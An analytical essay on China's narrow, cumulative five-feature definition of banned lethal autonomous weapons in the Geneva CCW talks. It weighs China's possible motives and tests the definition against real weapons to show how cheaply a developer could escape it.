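# China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons, and how to keep AI red lines from being empty

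## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the parts of a prohibition

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that find, choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict them, mainly in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). China has supported a ban since 2018, but only on weapons that have five features, and almost no real weapon has all five. A government can therefore support such a ban while giving up few if any weapons. Proposed limits on artificial intelligence could also be defined so narrowly that they prohibit almost nothing.

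### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention itself contains general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties can add new rules. The bans and restrictions are in five separate protocols, each for one kind of weapon. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), they cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and unexploded ordnance left by wars. Any party may propose another protocol, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

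A state can join the convention without accepting every protocol. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties to the convention, but only 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on unexploded ordnance. A new protocol would likewise bind only the states that accepted it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (Jamey Keaten, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026). This veto applies even to small matters. At Russia's insistence, the parties cut the time for talks on autonomous weapons from ten days in 2018 to seven in 2019 (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*). In November 2026, Russia's objections kept the word "negotiate" out of a conference's final report (Løvold,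 *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

Still, there is a decent case for the rule. A weapons treaty achieves little without the countries that build the weapons, and those countries are more likely to stay in a forum where nobody can outvote them. But drafters then have to look for wording that the most reluctant state can accept, and narrowing a definition is one of the easier concessions to make because the result can still be called a ban.

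The talks on autonomous weapons began in May 2014 with a four-day meeting of experts, which UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) calls "the very first step by States" on the subject. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties then set up a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), at their 2016 review conference. It started work in 2017.

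The GGE is a diplomatic conference open to every party to the convention, although its name suggests a small panel of specialists. More than 80 parties took part in 2018, according to the attendance list in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), as did the Red Cross and many campaign groups. The GGE also adopts its reports by consensus. It can recommend a treaty, but only the parties can decide to negotiate one, at their annual meetings or five-yearly review conferences.

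### What counts as autonomous, and the law that already applies

Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over a valley for two hours and hit any tank that its camera detects. The soldiers have chosen the valley, the two hours and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular tank or looks at a picture before the drone strikes, so the drone is a LAWS. If a pilot at a screen finds the tank and orders the strike, the same drone is not being used autonomously. The difference may lie in a software setting, which is one reason autonomous weapons are hard to define.

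The GGE's running draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes LAWS as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if people set the target's parameters in advance, as the soldiers in the example did, or if it can also be used only to destroy equipment.

Diplomats call a description like this a characterization. It identifies what the talks are about but doesn't itself ban anything. The GGE agreed in 2018 that a characterization should not prejudge policy, so the same document can contain a very broad characterization and a very narrow ban.

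The drone in the valley is subject to law already, whatever the diplomats in Geneva do. International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict, which comes partly from treaties such as the Geneva Conventions and partly from custom. Three of its duties matter here:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones.
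- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive next to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: they must take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing the weapon and the moment with civilians in mind, and calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

For the drone, distinction means attacking tanks and not tractors. Proportionality is harder, because a tank parked beside a crowded market is still a military target, and recognizing it doesn't settle whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution raises the question of who would call the drone back if refugees entered the valley in the second hour. These duties fall on states and people, not on the machine, so the soldiers who launch the drone must be able to judge beforehand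 how it will behave.

IHL also rules out some weapons entirely. If an army cannot direct a weapon at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires, the weapon is indiscriminate and its use is unlawful even without a new treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the states that have joined it to check whether each new weapon is lawful before they adopt it.

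The governments that want no new rules argue mainly that IHL applies to LAWS in full. Boulanin and colleagues report that in 2018 Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States leaned towards leaving things as they were for this reason. Nobody in the talks seriously disputes that IHL applies, but states disagree about how much it settles. Distinction, proportionality and precaution call for case-by-case judgement, and the states at the same meetings could not agree on what kind of human control those duties require, or whether they require it at all without a new rule. A treaty could settle that question, but not if it only repeated the three duties with the word "autonomous" added.

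### The parts of a prohibition

A ban has at least five parts: the definition of what it covers, the conduct it prohibits, the exceptions, who judges compliance, and its legal force. A flaw in any of them can make the ban fail. The GGE's draft of December 2025 is a useful example because it includes all five.

The draft mainly prohibits LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with IHL for some other reason. Other LAWS remain lawful, subject to conditions on use. The draft therefore has a wide definition of the weapons it covers and a much narrower definition of the ones states may not have.

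A prohibition also has to name each act it is meant to stop, because using, developing, making, keeping and selling a weapon are separate acts. According to UNODA's summaries, the CCW protocol on incendiary weapons restricts use, while the one on blinding lasers covers use and transfer. The GGE draft is wider. It would prohibit use, and under it states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Development is missing from that list, though a later clause would require states to take the prohibitions into account when they design and develop systems. A ban on use alone lets a state build and store the weapon, then decide during a war whether to comply with the ban.

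The draft has one exception to these duties. States may keep, acquire or transfer the smallest number of forbidden systems necessary to train with and to develop countermeasures, and must destroy them afterwards. This exception seems modest, whereas a much broader one, such as for "national defence", would nullify a weapons ban.

Under the draft, each state judges its own compliance through its own legal reviews. States may tell each other how they run these reviews, but only voluntarily and within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The draft provides for no inspector and no outside body to rule on disputed cases. Self-judgement is common in the law of war, but it makes precise wording more important. Two honest lawyers should be able to agree on whether the ban covers a system, and the phrase "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" is too imprecise for that. Almost any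 weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, for instance on an empty stretch of sea.

The last part of a prohibition is its legal force, which the draft leaves open. The GGE was working on elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which could mean a treaty or something much weaker. Boulanin and colleagues describe the options under discussion in 2018: a binding treaty, a political declaration, better application of existing law, or nothing. Strong verbs in the text do not settle the question either. At the GGE's meeting on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that "must" in the group's text reflects only obligations that each state already has.

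### How a ban can be hollow

A prohibition is hollow if it changes nothing. This can happen in three ways, and a hypothetical treaty on tanks can illustrate each.

- It covers nothing: states agree to ban tanks that can fly.
- It adds nothing to existing law: states agree that tank crews may not deliberately fire on civilians.
- It binds nobody: states agree to ban all tanks, in a declaration with no legal force that every army ignores.

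The flying-tank ban fails because of the weapon it defines, and the last ban because of its weak legal force. The ban on firing at civilians is harder to classify, since every part of it may be sound. It is empty only because existing law already contains the same rule. Restating a rule can still add something if states disagreed about what the old rule meant and the new text settles the disagreement. The test is whether anyone would have to act differently the day after the new rule took effect.

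Coverage and escape cost help assess whether a ban covers anything. Coverage is the share of existing or planned systems of concern that a definition catches. Escape cost is the money or performance a developer would have to give up to change a system just enough to fall outside the definition. A definition with high coverage can still be nearly worthless if its escape cost is low. If a treaty banned drones that attack "with no human involvement", the army in the example could avoid the ban by having a soldier press a button at launch and changing nothing else.

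Both measures depend heavily on whether a definition joins its conditions with "and" or with "or". A cumulative test, which China's 2022 paper uses for its five features, applies only when every condition is met at once, while an alternative test applies when any one of them is. Suppose, artificially, that each of five conditions is true of half of all systems, independently of the others. The cumulative test then catches one system in 32, about 3 percent, and the alternative test catches 31 in 32, about 97 percent. Real features are not independent, so the real gap may be smaller, but the cumulative test would still catch fewer systems. It is also easier to escape, because a developer has to remove only one feature, whichever is easiest, rather than all five.

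The other drafting choice is whether to define a weapon by its purpose or its capability. Purpose-based wording covers systems designed or intended to do a particular thing. The CCW's laser protocol, for example, covers lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness", so a laser built to disable sensors falls outside it even if it could also blind a soldier. Capability-based wording covers any system able to do the thing in question, whatever its makers intended. The GGE chose capability when it settled its characterization in September 2026, and its chair told the delegates that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function would decide whether the characterization covers it.

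A ban defined by a system's capability usually gives better coverage than one defined by its purpose, because outsiders struggle to prove a purpose and developers can easily restate it. But a capability test can also cover too much. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a literal reading of "capable" might make an ordinary sensor part of a weapon system merely because its data could feed an attack. Sari does not consider this breadth necessarily a flaw, but it gives governments an honest reason to ask for a narrower definition, and outsiders may be unable to tell such a request from an attempt to leave the ban covering almost nothing.

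This also applies to proposals about AI outside the military. An AI red line is a proposed absolute limit on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. One example is that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. This specifies a thing, an AI system, and a conduct, deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It doesn't specify what counts as deciding, whether there are exceptions, who would check compliance, or whether any government would be bound.

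## What China has proposed since 2016 and how its motives are read

In December 2016 China told the CCW's review conference that it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS. China's *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) did not yet define LAWS narrowly, and treated them as one broad class of weapons with serious faults. China doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, said that they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also expected them to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent.

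China thought that national weapon reviews could not solve these problems, because the reviews "vary from state to state" and their findings are not binding. It also wanted a strict definition of the human role in an attack, and considered "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use, too vague to serve as one.

### Five features and a ban on use

By April 2018 China had made indiscriminate killing, its main worry about LAWS in 2016, part of how it defined them. Elsa Kania, a researcher on Chinese military technology, quotes the new Chinese paper in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China now characterized LAWS by five features: lethality, autonomy, the impossibility of stopping them, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution", meaning that the machine learns and exceeds people's expectations. A drone that reliably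 told tanks from tractors therefore fell outside China's definition.

The 2018 paper also dropped China's earlier support for a binding protocol. China asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply, and it warned against any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology".

A few days later, on 13 April, the last day of the GGE's session, the Chinese delegation went further than its paper and announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, asked what the ban would cover. The delegation replied that China supported a ban on using these weapons but not on developing or producing them, as the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, recorded in *Report on Activities* (2018). The campaign still added China to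 its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew to 26. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected new law at the same session, so China was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list.

A ban on use alone is weak, but it has a close precedent in the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which China took as its model in 2016. That protocol bans only use and transfer.

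China's next paper, in December 2021, dealt with military AI in general. According to a summary in the state newspaper China Daily, China called on all countries, "major ones in particular", to be prudent with military AI, to keep weapon systems under human control, and to set up an international mechanism open to everyone. The technology site The Next Web headlined its article *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). The headline is compatible with the summary, because a promise of human control restricts very little until someone specifies how much control, and over which decisions.

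### The 2022 working paper

The five features returned in August 2022, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Paragraph 11 has the wording that diplomats and scholars have argued about since:

1. Lethality: "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility for termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
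4. Indiscriminate killing: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: by interacting with its environment the device learns by itself and expands its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

In 2022 China kept the wording of the features almost unchanged from 2018, but used them to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it would prohibit, instead of LAWS as a whole. It also added an "acceptable" class. The new position was broader in one respect, because it included weapons that lacked some of the features, which the 2018 description had excluded, as weapons to regulate.

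In paragraph 9 of the paper, China argued that a weapon may be autonomous at only some links of the kill chain, the steps from observing a target to attacking it, and that such a weapon need not be indiscriminate. A general ban, it said, could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defence. In paragraph 10, China concluded that states should sort autonomous weapons into two categories, prohibit the unacceptable ones and regulate the rest. It added that this sorting would not prevent further discussion about what LAWS are.

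The list in paragraph 11 begins with the words "should include but not limited to", which leave room for features beyond the five listed. In most legal lists those words widen a rule, but here they narrow the ban because the test is cumulative, so a weapon would also have to meet any added condition before the ban applied.

In paragraph 12, China wrote that weapons with "all of the five characteristics" are clearly inhumane, and that states could work towards a legal instrument against them on the example of the blinding-laser protocol. That model is attractive because it is a separate protocol inside the CCW, deals with a weapon that armies had not yet widely used, and leaves every other military laser lawful. China also invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, in effect admitting that those two features were not ready for a treaty.

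The usual reading of paragraph 12 is that a weapon must have all five features to deserve a ban. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reads it this way in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), and reports that China kept to this threshold through the GGE's sessions in 2025. Read literally, though, the paragraph says only that weapons with all five features deserve a ban. It doesn't rule out banning weapons with fewer, so China could accept a wider ban without contradicting the paper.

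Paragraph 13 describes the acceptable class of weapons, which may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are always under human control. People must be able to suspend these weapons at any time, and the weapons must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. This standard is fairly demanding, but paragraph 14 leaves each country to decide "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" in light of its national situation. Beyond that, China offered exchanges of practice, such as workshops and case studies.

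This nearly reverses the 2016 paper, in which China argued that national reviews could not deal with LAWS because they differed between states and had no binding force. By 2022 China was content to leave almost every autonomous weapon to national measures, which have the same two weaknesses.

Some weapons also fall into neither class. Suppose the drone that circles over a valley and hits any tank it detects had no radio link, so nobody could call it back. It would not be acceptable under paragraph 13, because people could not suspend it. It would not be unacceptable under the cumulative reading of paragraph 12 either, because it attacks only tanks and does not learn. China proposed to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, so neither measure would cover this drone. A state that wanted to build it could point out that the proposed ban did not apply. Other states could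 object that it failed the standard for acceptable weapons, but they would have no treaty to enforce that standard with.

### "When the conditions are mature"

In October 2025 China told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first seek consensus on a working characterization and on the scope of regulation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). Mako quotes nearly the same phrase, "when conditions are ripe", from a 2024 Chinese statement.

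In 2016, China had already called an agreed definition the precondition for discussing anything else. Still, a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol is much stronger than a willingness to negotiate one at some later time. In a body that works by consensus, any state unhappy with the scope, including China, can keep the conditions for negotiation from maturing.

China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November and addressed to that month's meeting of the CCW parties, does not call for a ban or include the five features. It supports more discussion in the GGE "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". It lists some of China's earlier papers, including the 2021 paper on military AI, but not the 2022 one. The omission is weak evidence of a retreat, because the document covers the whole of the CCW and a good part of it is about Chinese help with mine clearance.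 Mako, writing four months later, saw no shift in China's position.

China's votes in New York are less supportive than its statements in Geneva. The First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. A majority can adopt one, so China has no veto there, but a resolution doesn't oblige states to give up any weapon. The 2023 resolution did little more than stress that the matter was urgent and request a report from the Secretary-General on states' views. It passed by 164 votes to 5, and China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

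The 2025 text went further, calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. It passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Mako notes that China abstained again, while the United States and Russia voted against. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

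A government that urgently wanted a ban would probably have voted yes in 2023, since a yes vote committed it to nothing. However, China regards the CCW as the most appropriate forum and may not have wanted to encourage a rival process in New York. But China can also block whatever it dislikes in the CCW, so it might prefer that forum whether or not its support for a ban is sincere, and the preference is about equally consistent with both.

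### Why the definition might be so narrow

China's stated reason, in paragraph 9, is that broad bans would weaken legitimate defence. Outside observers have suggested further reasons, which fall into roughly four groups.

One reading is that China is being deliberately ambiguous. It wants credit for supporting a ban and the freedom to build what it likes, and a narrow definition provides both. Within days of the 2018 statement, Kania argued that a ban on weapons with all five features could be symbolic and could quietly legitimize autonomous weapons that lack one of them, such as a system with a shutdown switch. She connected this to "legal warfare", the Chinese military's term for using law to constrain and discredit an opponent. Talk of a ban might put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the subject, with little disadvantage to China. Eight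 years later, Mako comes to a similar conclusion. He calls the position "undeniably comfortable" and thinks it leaves room for weapons that a person supervises without approving each attack.

Research on Chinese sources also supports the view that China's ambiguity is deliberate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, a 2026 journal article, uses official, military and academic sources to map the debate inside China. It identifies three defining principles. One is the strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. The other two are that ethics should follow from national sovereignty rather than universal rules, and that human control means control led by the Communist Party. The article also finds that Chinese writers argue seriously about the ethics of military AI, so ambiguity need not mean indifference.

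Kania's best-known evidence is that on 13 April 2018, the day the delegation in Geneva announced its support for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, meant partly to explore new ideas for swarm combat. The delegation had said that the ban would not cover development, so the contest did not contradict its position, and there is no sign that the delegation and the air force coordinated. The contest is good evidence that the ban would not have stopped China from building such weapons, but it doesn't show much about why China proposed the ban.

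Chinese weapons programmes in general don't reveal the motive either, because a state would want them whether it was being cynical, bargaining hard or sincerely worried about a much worse machine. In 2018 Kania listed work on swarms, electronic warfare and AI support for commanders. In March 2026 Mako wrote that China was developing many of the autonomous capabilities that its definition leaves out, and that China publishes very little about how it reviews new weapons.

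More telling, I would say if this were a courtroom, is a dictionary.

The 2011 edition of the Chinese military's dictionary of terms defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania points out that this is much broader than the definition in the diplomats' 2018 paper. A weapon that distinguishes its targets is a typical AI weapon in the dictionary but is not a LAWS under the paper. Glossary and treaty definitions serve different purposes, and the dictionary was already seven years old, but it shows that Chinese official usage had included a broader definition.

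China's 2022 paper can be read as an opening position in a bargain. Negotiators rarely begin with the most they would accept, and the paper looks like a first offer because its list of features is open-ended, two of those features need better criteria, and its sorting into classes doesn't settle the definition of LAWS. Its structure is also close to what many treaty supporters want. Mako reports that in September 2025, 39 states called for negotiations on an instrument with two tiers, one of prohibitions and one of regulations. China had also proposed two tiers. The two proposals differ on where the line between the tiers falls, which states can negotiate.

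An opening position should change over time, but if Mako is right that the threshold stayed the same through 2025, China held its first offer for three years. China could still be waiting, because a state has no reason to make concessions before real negotiations begin, and Russia and the United States have been preventing those negotiations. In November 2026, the article *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* in the Austrian newspaper Heute listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the countries blocking binding rules, but not China.

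China's narrow definition may reflect caution about an immature technology. In 2016 China observed that most states denied that LAWS existed. A weapon that nobody admits to having is hard to define well, and a bad definition could cover air defences or civilian technology. In the 2022 paper China warned that the technologies behind LAWS have both civil and military uses, and that broadening the discussion would make agreement harder. A careful drafter might therefore start with the one weapon that everybody would condemn and widen the ban as the technology became clearer.

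This reasoning was stronger in 2016 than it is now. Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023) pointed to reports of armies using loitering munitions (weapons that wait over an area for a target), some of which could qualify as autonomous. Caution also doesn't explain the word "all". A drafter who is unsure what "evolution" means can leave it out. Requiring it makes the whole ban depend on the least certain of the five ideas.

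**The Chinese diplomats may be sincerely worried about weapons that nobody can control.** *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum, quotes researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. The delegates did not consider the definition narrow. They expected that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, above all in advanced countries like the United States. To someone who expects that, the five features describe the weapons of the next decade, and it is sensible to ban them in advance.

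Kania is sceptical of China's diplomacy, but she gives a further reason to take China's proposal seriously. Chinese military culture prizes centralized control, and commanders who hesitate to give their own officers much discretion are unlikely to want a weapon that ignores orders and rewrites its own abilities. This also means that China would lose nothing by banning such a weapon. It could have chosen the ban for that reason even if it sincerely fears the weapon and wants it banned.

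The proposal's weak point is that it would restrict only use. A machine that nobody can stop, and that learns in unexpected ways, is dangerous even during testing. Anyone who really feared such a machine would want to ban its development, but China expressly declined to do so in 2018. In the 2022 paper, China did ask countries for "self-restraint" in research and development, but left this to each country's own conscience.

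China's position may not have a single motive. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023, *Chinese Journal of International Politics*) traces China's ambivalence to domestic competition. People working in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy have different habits and ideas about how much control a human should keep, and these pull the national position in different directions. The narrow definition lets China support a ban that leaves out the uses of AI it regards as beneficial. On this account, the diplomats could be worried while the air force is ambitious and the technology ministries are protective of their industry, and the five features would be wording that none of them had to oppose. This explanation fits the odd week in April 2018 better than a single plan does, but it is flexible enough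 to fit almost anything.

### Britain's former definition

Britain also had a very demanding definition of autonomous weapons. At the GGE's session in November 2017, it reserved the term for systems that understand a high level of intent, while Norway offered a wider definition, as Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*. A drone that could only find tanks in a valley would not meet the British definition. To meet it, a drone told to keep the enemy from crossing a river would have to understand the purpose of the order and decide for itself what to attack. No weapon of the time came near that, and a House of Lords committee criticized the definition in 2018.

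Britain and China both defined LAWS narrowly, although Britain opposed new law and China supported it. The narrow definition let both governments discuss LAWS at length without calling their existing weapons into question. States with advanced militaries have an ordinary interest in a definition that excludes their own equipment, so a narrow one is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese motive, such as a doctrine of legal warfare. China differed in attaching its definition to a call for a ban, and so received credit that Britain did not.

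### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The argument has gone on since 2018 because most of the known facts fit several explanations. Deliberate ambiguity probably fits the record best, since it explains the word "all", the limit to use and the abstentions together. But none of these three facts is conclusive, and a concrete offer would reveal more about China's motives than another statement of principle.

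Other states could propose a ban on every lethal autonomous weapon that nobody can stop once it has started, even if it is neither indiscriminate nor able to learn. This would keep China's first three features and drop the last two. A government that feared uncontrollable machines should be glad to accept. One that was bargaining would accept in return for a concession, perhaps a looser rule elsewhere. One that was cautious about the technology would ask what "stop" means, such as whether a radio link that the enemy can jam is good enough, and would agree once it had a clear answer. A government that wanted only the appearance of a ban would keep delaying by saying that conditions were not yet mature.

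Even this test could mislead, because a refusal would not prove bad faith. Armies have a legitimate military reason to want weapons that keep operating after the enemy cuts their communications. If China drafted criteria for autonomy and evolution, which it invited in 2022, and they could cover a weapon that somebody might actually build, caution would be a much more plausible explanation. Support for a ban on developing the five-feature weapon would also be evidence of real concern, because a sincere government would give up almost nothing by backing it.

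The most useful evidence is probably inside the Chinese military. If its procurement rules require every autonomous weapon to have a working means of shutdown, then China already follows the standard for acceptable weapons in paragraph 13, and its diplomats could offer that standard as a binding rule while giving up little. If the rules allow weapons that nobody can recall, the 2022 paper sets a stricter standard than China follows. China's weapon reviews under Article 36 would contain much of the answer, and China could publish at least the review criteria without revealing any weapon's design.

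## Testing the definition against real weapons

Outsiders may never settle why China defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly, but anyone with a list of weapons can check what the definition would ban. Three questions are enough for a first check, and they work for any prohibition:

1. Coverage: which existing or planned systems fall under the definition?
2. Addition: what would become unlawful that is lawful now?
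3. Escape cost: what is the cheapest change that takes a system out of the definition, and would the changed system still be dangerous?

An answer about what a definition covers should name specific weapons, because almost any definition sounds sensible until someone applies it to one. Judging what a ban adds requires comparing it with existing law, which for weapons is mostly international humanitarian law (IHL). To judge how hard a ban is to escape, it helps to imagine an engineer whose employer wants to keep the weapon but have it fall outside the definition.

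The question about danger matters because changing something so that a ban no longer covers it isn't always evasion. A ban on cars without brakes succeeds if it leads every maker to fit brakes. A ban on red tanks covers real tanks and adds to existing law, but an army can escape it by repainting its tanks, which remain as dangerous as before.

### Thirty-two combinations

If each of China's five features is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. A cumulative test, which requires all five features, bans one combination. An alternative test, which requires only one feature, bans 31. Drafters could also choose a threshold in between. A ban on weapons with at least four of the features would cover 6 combinations, at least three would cover 16, and at least two would cover 26.

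If China had simply written "or", its definition would have been too broad. It would have included rifles, since one of the 31 combinations is a weapon with a lethal payload and none of the other listed features. A more sensible version would take lethality and autonomy as given, since the talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, and ban those that also have at least one of the other three features. That would cover 7 combinations.

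The counts show how many combinations of features a test covers, not what share of real weapons it would catch. One combination may describe a thousand models and another none. For example, a definition of a rifle could require a barrel, stock, trigger, sights and magazine. That cumulative test would also cover only one combination in 32, but it would catch most of the rifles in any army. A long list of required features excludes few of the intended weapons if those features usually occur together.

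The features in China's definition mostly don't occur together, and two of them, indiscriminate killing and learning, make each other less likely. A weapon usually kills regardless of target because it is too simple to tell targets apart, while a weapon that learns needs sensors and computing power, which would normally help it tell them apart. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021), a paper from the London think tank IISS, counts a weapon as a LAWS only if it can identify legitimate targets by itself and break off an attack when, for example, civilians are at risk. It is hard to see how any weapon could meet that definition and also be indiscriminate in China's sense.

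### Eight weapons against the five features

Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, on the usual definition, armies have had autonomous weapons for decades. Their examples include radar-hunting missiles, missile interceptors and mines. One often-cited interceptor is the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that defends a ship at close range. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a Tsinghua University report on the politics of human control, lists the Phalanx among the systems that the United States has defended as helping people aim at incoming fire.

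Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) covers 24 models, including Israel's Harpy, Turkey's Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. In an article for the Red Cross, Bode and Watts (2023) write that loitering munitions have already been used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) includes a Chinese example, a small uncrewed helicopter called Blowfish.

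The public record on the newer weapons is poor. Watts and Bode worked from brochures, press releases, news reports and social media, and they warn that a munition may have autonomous functions that no army has ever switched on. Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate. The sources in the table identify the systems, and the answers come from applying China's wording to them. A question mark after an answer means it is doubtful, and a question mark alone means the answer could go either way.

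| System | Lethal payload | No human control | No way to stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | No | Lundgren and Wood |
| Phalanx ship's gun | Yes | No? | No | No | No | Zhu and colleagues |
| Harpy, original version | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No? | No | Watts and Bode |
| Kargu-2 | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No? | Watts and Bode |
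| Lancet-3, in use in Ukraine | Yes | No? | No? | No? | No? | Watts and Bode |
| Blowfish | Yes | ? | No? | No? | No? | Stop Killer Robots |
| Tank-hunting drone with no radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Hypothetical |
| Drone that attacks anyone, with no radio link, and keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical |

Only the invented weapon in the last row has all five features. The six real systems were hand-picked, so the table can't prove that the definition covers no real weapons. But a counterexample would have to be a weapon that learns in the field, can't be stopped, and kills indiscriminately.

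The landmine comes closest to meeting the definition. It carries an explosive charge, works with no operator present, and explodes under soldiers and farmers alike. Nobody can call it back, although a deminer can dig it up and some mines switch themselves off after a time. It fails on learning, because it works the same way after thirty years as it did on the first day. It might also fail on autonomy, because a pressure switch sounds more "automatic" than autonomous, a distinction China asked the GGE to make in paragraph 8 of the 2022 paper.

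Watts and Bode list China among the users of the Harpy. It can stay in the air for nine hours, searching for radio frequencies that its operators have chosen, and it dives on a matching radar without anyone supervising the attack. One feature in China's definition is killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The Harpy disregards conditions, because it cannot tell whether the radar stands next to a hospital, but it does not disregard the target, because it checks the radar's signal. This one feature therefore contains a cumulative test of its own. If a weapon has to disregard all three things, almost any sensor takes it out of the definition, perhaps even a mine's pressure plate if only a heavy vehicle can trigger it.

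"Absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody intervenes at any point, in which case a single button press would exclude a weapon from the definition. It could also mean that nobody controls the weapon throughout, which would include weapons that people control part of the time. Some weapons fit the phrase in one setting but not another. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, can reportedly attack radars by itself, but a person guides it when it uses its camera. China didn't explain which setting would count.

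### The cheapest way out

If the invented drone in the last row had a radio receiver and a code that made it break off, it would still attack anyone it met and still learn, but it would have only four of the five features, so the ban would no longer apply. Any weapon with a working stop command falls outside the definition, however bad its other features are. Adding a stop command is also practical. Watts and Bode report that the Harpy's designers later developed a datalink so that people could designate targets from a distance, and such a link could presumably also carry an order to stop.

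The command might not have to work well. China's condition is that there is "no way" to terminate the operation, so a single way may be enough to exempt a weapon, even a radio link that the enemy jams on the first day of a war. China also didn't specify who must be able to stop the weapon. According to media reports that Watts and Bode cite, the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese munition much like the Harpy, can abandon its attack if the target radar switches off. A lawyer could argue, though it would be a stretch, that this counts as a way to terminate the operation, even though only the enemy can use it.

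Under a cumulative test, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, so a developer can avoid the definition by removing whichever feature costs least to remove. Under an alternative test, any one feature is enough, so the developer would have to remove all five, at roughly the sum of their separate costs.

Adding a stop command requires a receiver and makes the drone somewhat more vulnerable, since an enemy may detect or jam the link. Teaching a crude weapon to recognize targets is probably harder. The easiest change may be to freeze the drone's software at take-off and let it learn between missions instead. Its owner would keep much of the benefit of learning, and the drone would still be unstoppable and still attack anyone it met. The worst effect of the word "all" in China's paper is that developers can choose which danger to remove, and they will remove the one that is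 least useful to them.

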